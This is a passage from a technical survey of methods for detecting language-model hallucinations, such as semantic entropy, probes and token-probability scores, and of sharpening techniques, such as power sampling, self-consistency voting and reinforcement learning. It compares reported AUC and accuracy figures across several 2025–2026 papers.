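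Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.790, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. The AUC was 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a probe on the final hidden state.

Semantic entropy beat a probe that could also have detected consistent errors, so Farquhar and colleagues infer that arbitrary errors make up a large part of all errors. The inference is indirect, since the probe may have been weak. It learned from only 400 examples per question set.

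Longer texts need an extra step because samples can differ without any of them being wrong. For the same sentence of a biography, one sample might describe the person's family and another their career. The researchers therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the researchers computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether they were true, though the test was small, with only 150 claims.

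### Results on newer models

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets using the same sampled answers. The table gives AUC scores averaged over its question-answering datasets.

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Five samples, with probabilities | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
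| SelfCheck-NLI | Five samples | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities of one answer | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| CCS | Hidden states, without labels | 0.555 | 0.538 | 0.582 | 0.617 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states, with labels | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Semantic entropy did worse than perplexity on all four models, although perplexity needs only one answer. On mathematics, semantic entropy scored about 0.51 for both Llama models, which is close to guessing.

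These scores aren't directly comparable with the original 0.790, because the newer test used five samples instead of ten and included multiple-choice and reading-passage questions. But having fewer samples can't fully explain the lower scores, since SelfCheck-NLI used the same five samples and scored higher on every model.

One possible reason is that SelfCheck-NLI tests whether the samples support the answer being checked, while semantic entropy gives one score to the whole question. If ten samples split into groups of five, three and two, the entropy is 1.03 nats whether the answer being checked belongs to the group of five or the group of two.

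The best detectors in the table use hidden states, which may contain information that doesn't appear in the model's answers. But CCS also uses hidden states and scored low, so access to them doesn't guarantee a high score. SAPLMA also had the advantage of training on labelled answers from the same datasets it was tested on, while semantic entropy needs no such labels.

### Errors that every sample repeats

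Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested detectors separately on consistent errors. They counted an error as consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as that answer. Among Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples but just as many consistent errors, or slightly more, so consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

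The table shows the range of AUC scores for four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, each tested on trivia and science questions.

| Detector | Errors that varied | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe tested on a new dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe tested on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

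Semantic entropy's failure to detect consistent errors follows almost directly from their definition. A consistent error has zero entropy, so a correct answer's entropy can only be equal or higher. If 80% of correct answers also have zero entropy and ties count as half, the AUC is 0.40. The few scores slightly above 0.5 presumably arise because the detector used different samples or weights from those used to define the errors.

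The results for the other detectors are more informative, because they don't fail on consistent errors by definition. All of them, including the probes, did worse on these errors. A wrong answer that the model repeats every time is therefore harder to distinguish from a correct one in the hidden states too, though the probes still partly succeeded.

If a model gives an answer with probability p, ten independent samples will all give that answer with probability p¹⁰, which is below 5% when p is below 0.74. Ten matching answers therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the model gives this answer at least 74% of the time. With five matching answers, the bound is only 55%.

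Agreement among repeated samples suggests that the model gives an answer a high probability for that prompt and those sampling settings. If the model were well calibrated, its high-probability answers would usually be right, so agreement would be good evidence of truth. But post-training often damages calibration, and even a calibrated model gives a high probability to some wrong answers. If most of the training text repeats a misconception, every sample may repeat it too.

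Disagreement between samples doesn't prove that an answer is false either. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking how many people sit on a criminal jury. The accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

### When samples or groups hide the uncertainty

Some errors look consistent only because the program took too few samples. If the model gives its leading answer a probability of 90%, five samples will all agree 59% of the time, and ten will all agree 35% of the time. Truncation makes this worse because, with top-p at 0.9, as in the original study, a token with a probability of at least 0.9 is the only one the program can sample.

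One correction uses the Good–Turing idea to estimate how many meanings exist, including those that haven't appeared:

K̂ = K × N / (N − n₁),

where N is the number of samples, K is the number of groups and n₁ is the number of groups with only one member. Ten samples in groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1 give 4 × 10 / 8 = 5, which suggests that one meaning is missing. But if all ten samples form one group, n₁ is zero and the estimate stays at one. The correction therefore can't help in the case where semantic entropy most needs it.

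Grouping can also separate answers that belong together or combine answers that don't. In the original study, a model answered a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service with "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

The opposite mistake is to merge answers that differ. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts). The share of wrong answers whose samples all fell into one group ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts. But two summaries that differ in one figure can have very similar embeddings, so samples in the same group may not repeat the same error.

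The results for GPT-5.4 suggest that grouping the samples hid useful differences between them. On the financial summaries, ordinary semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.492. A version that used how similar the samples were, without grouping them, had an AUC of 0.750 on the same samples. For reading the amounts on handwritten cheques, the AUCs were 0.500 and 0.774.

Post-training can make a model's answers similar even when it is unsure. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Detectors based on sampling scored exactly 0.500 on these questions, no better than guessing, because they gave every question the same value. The entropy of the token probabilities scored 0.603, which is better than guessing but too weak to rely on.

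The base version of Qwen3-14B produced a single group for only 1.0% of questions, so Liu attributes the effect to post-training. The size of the effect is less certain, because it depends on the grouping method. The 40% figure comes from comparing pairs of adjacent words, and grouping by embeddings raised it to 79%. A base model may also vary its wording more, so comparing word pairs could count rewordings of the same answer as different answers.

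### Training a model to vary its answers

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, tried to make a model's uncertainty show up as differences between its samples. When Llama 3 8B answered reading questions, all ten samples were identical for about 12% of its wrong answers. The researchers trained models on several wordings of each correct answer. They expected the samples to differ only in wording when a model had learned a fact, and to differ in the answer as well when it had not.

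With the cut-off set to pass 80% of right answers, the share of wrong answers that semantic entropy missed fell from 33.7% to 19.0% on questions from Google searches and from 30.3% to 22.4% on the reading questions.

On trivia questions, the training raised Llama's AUC from 0.778 to 0.807 but lowered its accuracy from 69.3% to 60.8%. The drop in accuracy may explain part of the gain in AUC. If the training turned some correct answers into arbitrary errors, those errors would be easy to detect and would raise the AUC.

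A second method avoided this problem by training the model to prefer a list of varied wordings to a list of near copies. This raised the AUC to 0.816 and left accuracy at 69.5%. But variety doesn't explain every improvement. On the Google questions, ordinary fine-tuning with one answer per question raised Llama's AUC from 0.676 to 0.745, almost the same as the 0.746 from the second method.

### Adding token probabilities or a second model

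Even if ten samples have the same meaning, their token probabilities may show that the model nearly chose something else. Pawar and colleagues tested two ways to use this. Their gated method uses semantic entropy when the samples differ in meaning and a classifier trained on token probabilities when they don't. Their stacked method uses one classifier, trained on both semantic entropy and token probabilities, for every question.

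The stacked method was best or tied for best in 11 of 26 combinations of dataset and model, and its AUC was within 0.05 of the best in 20. Scores based only on disagreement in meaning were best in one combination. No method was reliably the best on any dataset, because the leader's 95% confidence interval always overlapped that of at least one competitor. The two trained methods also need labelled examples from the task.

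Token probabilities can't reveal every repeated error. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of wrong answers whose samples formed one group had lower token uncertainty than the typical correct answer.

Token probabilities may also make repeated sampling unnecessary. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, score a single answer by comparing the entropy at each token with a reference collection from correct answers:

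CES = √(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy)),

where F(x) is the share of reference tokens whose entropy is at most x. If these shares are 0.49 for the mean and 0.81 for the maximum, the score is 0.63. Across ten models and eight datasets, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between this score and methods that sample repeatedly. That doesn't prove the methods are equally good, but the single-answer score is much cheaper. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that token entropy is higher in wrong answers than in right ones, so it doesn't cover errors that the model makes with confidence.

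A different model may not make the same error. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. They therefore ran each answer through a second model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and combined its output with the original probe's. For probes trained and tested on the same dataset, the average AUC on consistent errors rose from 0.81 to 0.86.

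Some of this gain comes from using a model with more knowledge. When Qwen2.5 72B checked a 7-billion-parameter model, the best combination did not use the smaller model's probe. But checking the same 7-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also raised the AUC, from 0.825 to 0.845, so a second model can help even when it is smaller.

### Matching the detector to the error

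Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting errors on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They asked each factual question in up to 30 rewordings, with different instructions and sampling settings, and sorted the questions that a model first got wrong into three types:

- A semantic illusion is an error that the model corrects under at least one of these conditions.
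- A confabulation is an error where the model is wrong under every condition and never expresses doubt.
- Expressed uncertainty covers the remaining cases, where the model is never right but says at least once that it is unsure.

This use of "confabulation" is nearly the reverse of Farquhar's, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. The two definitions overlap only in part:

| Behaviour, without expressed doubt | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
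|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| A different wrong answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer every time | Consistent error | Confabulation |

Other researchers still use the older meaning of "confabulation", as in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, so the claim that a method detects confabulations can mean different things in different papers.

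Kim and colleagues compared three types of methods. Methods based on the model's stated confidence were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting confabulations, which they define as containing no expressed uncertainty. Methods based on disagreement among samples were best at correcting semantic illusions. Methods that read internal states were best at detecting confabulations, which they detected more often than semantic illusions.

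The pattern is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Each group had only two to four methods, some methods belonged to more than one group, and results varied widely within groups. When models were not invited to admit doubt, the seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 34.2% of confabulations and 35.6% of semantic illusions, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points across methods.

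The instructions also changed the kinds of errors the models made. When one of the prompts included the option to say "I don't know", the share of errors that counted as confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, and the share that expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The models therefore admitted doubt on most of the questions that had counted as confabulations. The share of semantic illusions hardly changed, going from 62% to 64%. The detectors missed about half of the remaining confabulations.

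## Sharpening the distribution over whole answers

Repeated samples can also help a program choose a better answer. Programs usually do this by making the model's likely outputs even more likely, which researchers call sharpening. The results differ depending on whether a program sharpens the distribution over tokens, whole texts or answers.

Suppose a reply starts with token A with probability 0.6 or token B with probability 0.4. A has six equally likely continuations, so each of those texts has a probability of 0.1, while B has only one, so that text has a probability of 0.4. A temperature of 0.5 squares the next-token probabilities and rescales them, which gives A a probability of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts instead gives each A text a weight of 0.01 and the B text a weight of 0.16, so B has a probability of 0.16 / 0.22, or 73%.

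Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derive the general relation. If we raise the probabilities of whole texts to a power α, the next token v gets a weight of

p(v)^α × Σ p(rest | v)^α, where the sum runs over every possible continuation.

The first factor is ordinary low-temperature sampling. With α = 2, the sum is 1/6 for A and 1 for B. Sharpening whole texts therefore favours a token that leads to one very probable text over a token that leads to many texts that are each less probable.

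Sharpening helps if the six A texts give six different wrong answers. If they are six wordings of the right answer, sharpening lowers the probability of that answer, which started at 60%.

### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed sampling from this sharpened distribution over texts, which they call the power distribution. Rescaling its probabilities would take another impossibly large sum over all texts. But it is easy to compute how much more weight one text has than another, and the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method, needs only such ratios. With α = 4, their program works as follows:

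1. It writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 0.25.
2. It picks a random position in the text so far, keeps everything before that position and rewrites the rest.
3. It computes r = [p(new) / p(old)]^α × q(old) / q(new), where p is the model's probability for a text and q is the probability that the rewriting step would propose it. It accepts the new version if r is at least 1, and otherwise accepts it with probability r.
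4. After ten rewriting attempts, it adds another block and repeats the process until the reply ends.

The q terms stop the program from favouring texts merely because it proposes them often. In the example with A and B, suppose α is 2 and the program rewrites the whole text at temperature 1, so that q equals p. A move from an A text to the B text has r = 4² × 1/4 = 4, so the program always accepts it. Since the program proposes B 40% of the time, it moves from A to B 40% of the time. A move back has r = 1/4, so from B the program proposes an A text 60% of the time and accepts a quarter of those proposals, which means it moves to A 15% of the time. In the long run, it spends 40 / (40 + 15), or 73%, of its time at B, which matches the direct calculation.

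Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which they used to train the models on mathematics problems. These are the percentages of problems solved with one reply each:

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
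| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the Qwen models, power sampling came within 4 points of reinforcement learning in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the training didn't cover. But lowering the temperature alone accounts for most of the gain in mathematics (19.4 of the 25.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B). Power sampling's 59.8-point lead over GRPO for Phi in programming is misleading, because the training had made that model worse. The two Qwen models have identical scores for ordinary sampling in programming and on a set of science questions (27.8%), so the table may contain a copying error.

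Because of the rewriting, power sampling generates many more tokens than ordinary sampling. For a reply of T tokens, the increase is a factor of about 10 × T / (4 × 192). This factor grows with length, from 8.84 for the average mathematics reply of 679 tokens to about 40 for a reply of 3,072 tokens, the maximum in these tests.

### Faster versions and an independent test

Ji and colleagues avoid the repeated rewriting by estimating the sum over continuations directly. At each step, their program takes eight leading candidates and samples eight trial continuations of each. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this cut the average time per mathematics problem from 2.5 to 0.22 minutes, and the model solved 75.8% of the problems. The scores they list for the original sampler on both Qwen models are identical to Karan and Du's, so they were probably copied and don't count as a replication.

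*Power-SMC* (2026) develops several candidate texts in parallel and reports equal or better accuracy at up to 17.6 times the speed. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) keeps the original algorithm but concentrates the rewriting where entropy is high and the model is more likely to be choosing between real alternatives. Another 2026 paper, which has the same main title as Karan and Du's, *Reasoning with Sampling*, does the same.

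In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) independently tested the original algorithm on three other models and found smaller gains than Karan and Du had. On 500 mathematics problems, power sampling beat ordinary sampling by 2.35 to 3.5 points, and reinforcement learning scored about 10 points higher than power sampling. The gains were smaller partly because the ordinary sampling was done at temperature 0.6, which already sharpens the distribution. Power sampling also mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve. With eight runs per problem, one model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once using power sampling, compared with 408 using ordinary sampling.

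On harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, power sampling had no consistent advantage over greedy decoding, and the share of replies without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Zhang and colleagues allowed replies of up to 8,192 tokens but kept the original 16 blocks and ten rewriting attempts per block, so each block was much longer than in the original tests. More attempts might have helped, but they would have required even more computation.

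Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that none of these samplers reaches the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. In a Power-SMC run with 64 parallel texts, the final texts came from only six distinct beginnings. They tried a simpler rule that, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable of 16 texts and copies them. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% with this rule, 70.6% with Power-SMC and 63.1% with a low temperature alone. On science questions, the rule scored 1.5 to 3.2 points lower than Power-SMC, but generating several complete replies and picking the one with the highest average log-probability per token did slightly better.

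Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution, using a text's log-probability under the original model as the reward. This gave the best results for an instruction-tuned Qwen model (78.4% in mathematics), but the base version collapsed into overly short replies, for the same reason that exact search favoured empty translations. The samplers avoid this partly because they only approximate the power distribution.

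### Voting over reasoning paths

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* instead sharpens the distribution over answers, by sampling many reasoning paths and choosing the most common final answer. As the number of samples grows, the chosen answer is increasingly likely to be the model's most probable one. In the example with A and B, if six A texts gave the same answer, their votes would be counted together and that answer would usually win.

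Suppose a question has only one plausible wrong answer. If each sample is right with probability p, the number of right answers follows a binomial distribution. These are the chances, in per cent, that the majority is right:

| Samples | p = 0.6 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 5 | 68 | 32 |
| 25 | 85 | 15 |
| 101 | 98 | 2 |

Voting raises accuracy when p is above one half and lowers it when p is below, as *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) notes using the same model. If there are many wrong answers, the right one only has to be the most common. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that a right answer with a 20% share can win if the wrong answers all differ from each other. But if the right answer has 30% and one wrong answer has 40%, taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

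Voting can lower the chance of a right answer on most questions in a hard set. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew at least 64 samples for each of 198 difficult science questions. Voting was less likely than a single sample to give the right answer on 56.6% of the questions for a Qwen model and 65.7% for a Llama model. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The average can rise even when most questions get worse, because the losses are often small and some gains are large. If 10% of a model's answers to a question are right, voting can lower the chance of a right answer by at most 10 points, but if the right answer leads with 40%, voting can raise its chance by up to 60 points.

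Reasoning can make wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Weighting votes by the model's confidence didn't help. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and test beat plain voting after a correction for the number of comparisons.

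Even so, in Ji and colleagues' mathematics tests, voting over 16 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 78.9% of the problems, more than either version of power sampling and slightly more than GRPO (78.5%).

Votes are hard to count when the answers are computer programs, so Arzhantsev and colleagues sharpen the answer distribution without counting finished answers. For a whole-number power K, the sharpened weight m(a | x)^K equals the average, over sets of K independent reasoning traces, of the product of the answer's probabilities given each trace. In its simplest form, their method writes K traces and then a single answer, weighting each candidate token by the product of its probabilities after each trace. A token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 after two traces gets a weight of 0.06, while a token with 0.4 after both gets 0.16. They report that the method does better than voting and power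 sampling in programming, gets results close to those of voting in mathematics, and runs up to 38 times as fast as power sampling.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If sampling alone can match reinforcement learning, the training may mostly make answers more likely that the base model could already give. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then

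pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

averaged over the problems. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Its average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 47.5%, but its average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several model families and in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with few attempts but worse with many. The researchers concluded that the trained models' reasoning paths were already in the base model's distribution, whereas training on a stronger model's outputs could add new ones.

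Zhang and colleagues found a similar convergence on 120 AIME problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |

To find where the gain came from, they let the base model write the text but used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Starting every reply with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of it on its own.

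The base model can therefore write most of a good solution, but general sharpening doesn't produce the remaining tokens. When Zhang and colleagues kept the "Alright" opening but used the base model's own top token at the points of disagreement, pass@1 was 14.7%, compared with 18.4% when they used the trained model's tokens. Rules that inserted "Wait", a word the trained model often uses, at fixed kinds of position lowered accuracy.

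Other work supports the view that training mainly redistributes probability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which scores replies with an automatic check. It finds that training changed the output distribution but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training can damage performance on problems the base model rarely solves. Training can reinforce a correct solution only if the model samples one, and at a success rate of 1%, eight samples all fail 92% of the time.

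There is also evidence that training adds abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems a model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. This alone is weak evidence because, as with facts missing from 1,000 samples, 256 failures don't rule out a small chance of success. A second round of attempts would solve some of these problems without any training. This objection doesn't apply to a second result, that training only on the hardest problems, those with no successes in eight attempts, raised pass@256 above the base model's on both tests. Ordinary training also made some problems solvable, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others.

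*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning only sharpens the distribution when a model has already trained on worked solutions to the same questions. But 32 attempts may be too few to show whether the training did more than sharpen, since Zhang and colleagues' trained model was still ahead at 128.

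*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) used a different kind of training, based on the model's own consensus answers, which raised majority-vote accuracy by 2.4 to 3.3 points on four hard tests. Pure sharpening can't explain that gain, because it can't turn a wrong leading answer into a right one.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. Models improve mostly on easy problems during training. They can learn to solve some hard problems, but they forget how to solve others, and on heavily trained subjects the forgetting can hide the gain. If so, the result of a pass@k test depends on which problems the model was trained on and for how long.

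The dispute also depends on what counts as an ability. Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation gives every text a nonzero probability, so no solution is strictly outside the base model's distribution. Lucky guesses also raise scores when k is high. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would get 23% of them right at least once in 256 attempts. Base models may benefit more from lucky guesses because their answers vary more.

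### How much depends on checking the answer

The base model in the AIME tests solved 10% of the problems in one attempt and 62% in 256, so a single sample greatly understates what it can produce. But much of this ability can't be used without a way to identify the right attempt, such as software tests or a proof checker. On the 2024 competition, at least one of 16 samples was right for 36.7% of the problems, but the most common answer among the 16 was right for only 16.7%.

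Power sampling doesn't need a checker while it runs, but nearly all the evidence that it helps comes from tasks with checkable answers. Karan and Du also relied on known answers when they compared values of α by accuracy on the mathematics test. Their one test without checkable answers used 805 general requests, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 7.05% to 8.59%, but Phi did slightly better with a low temperature (18.15%) than with power sampling (17.65%).

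Like a low temperature, power sampling makes a wrong answer more likely when it is already the most likely answer. If the wrong answer has a probability of 60% and the right one 40%, and the model can produce each through only one text, setting α to 4 raises the wrong answer's probability to 84%.
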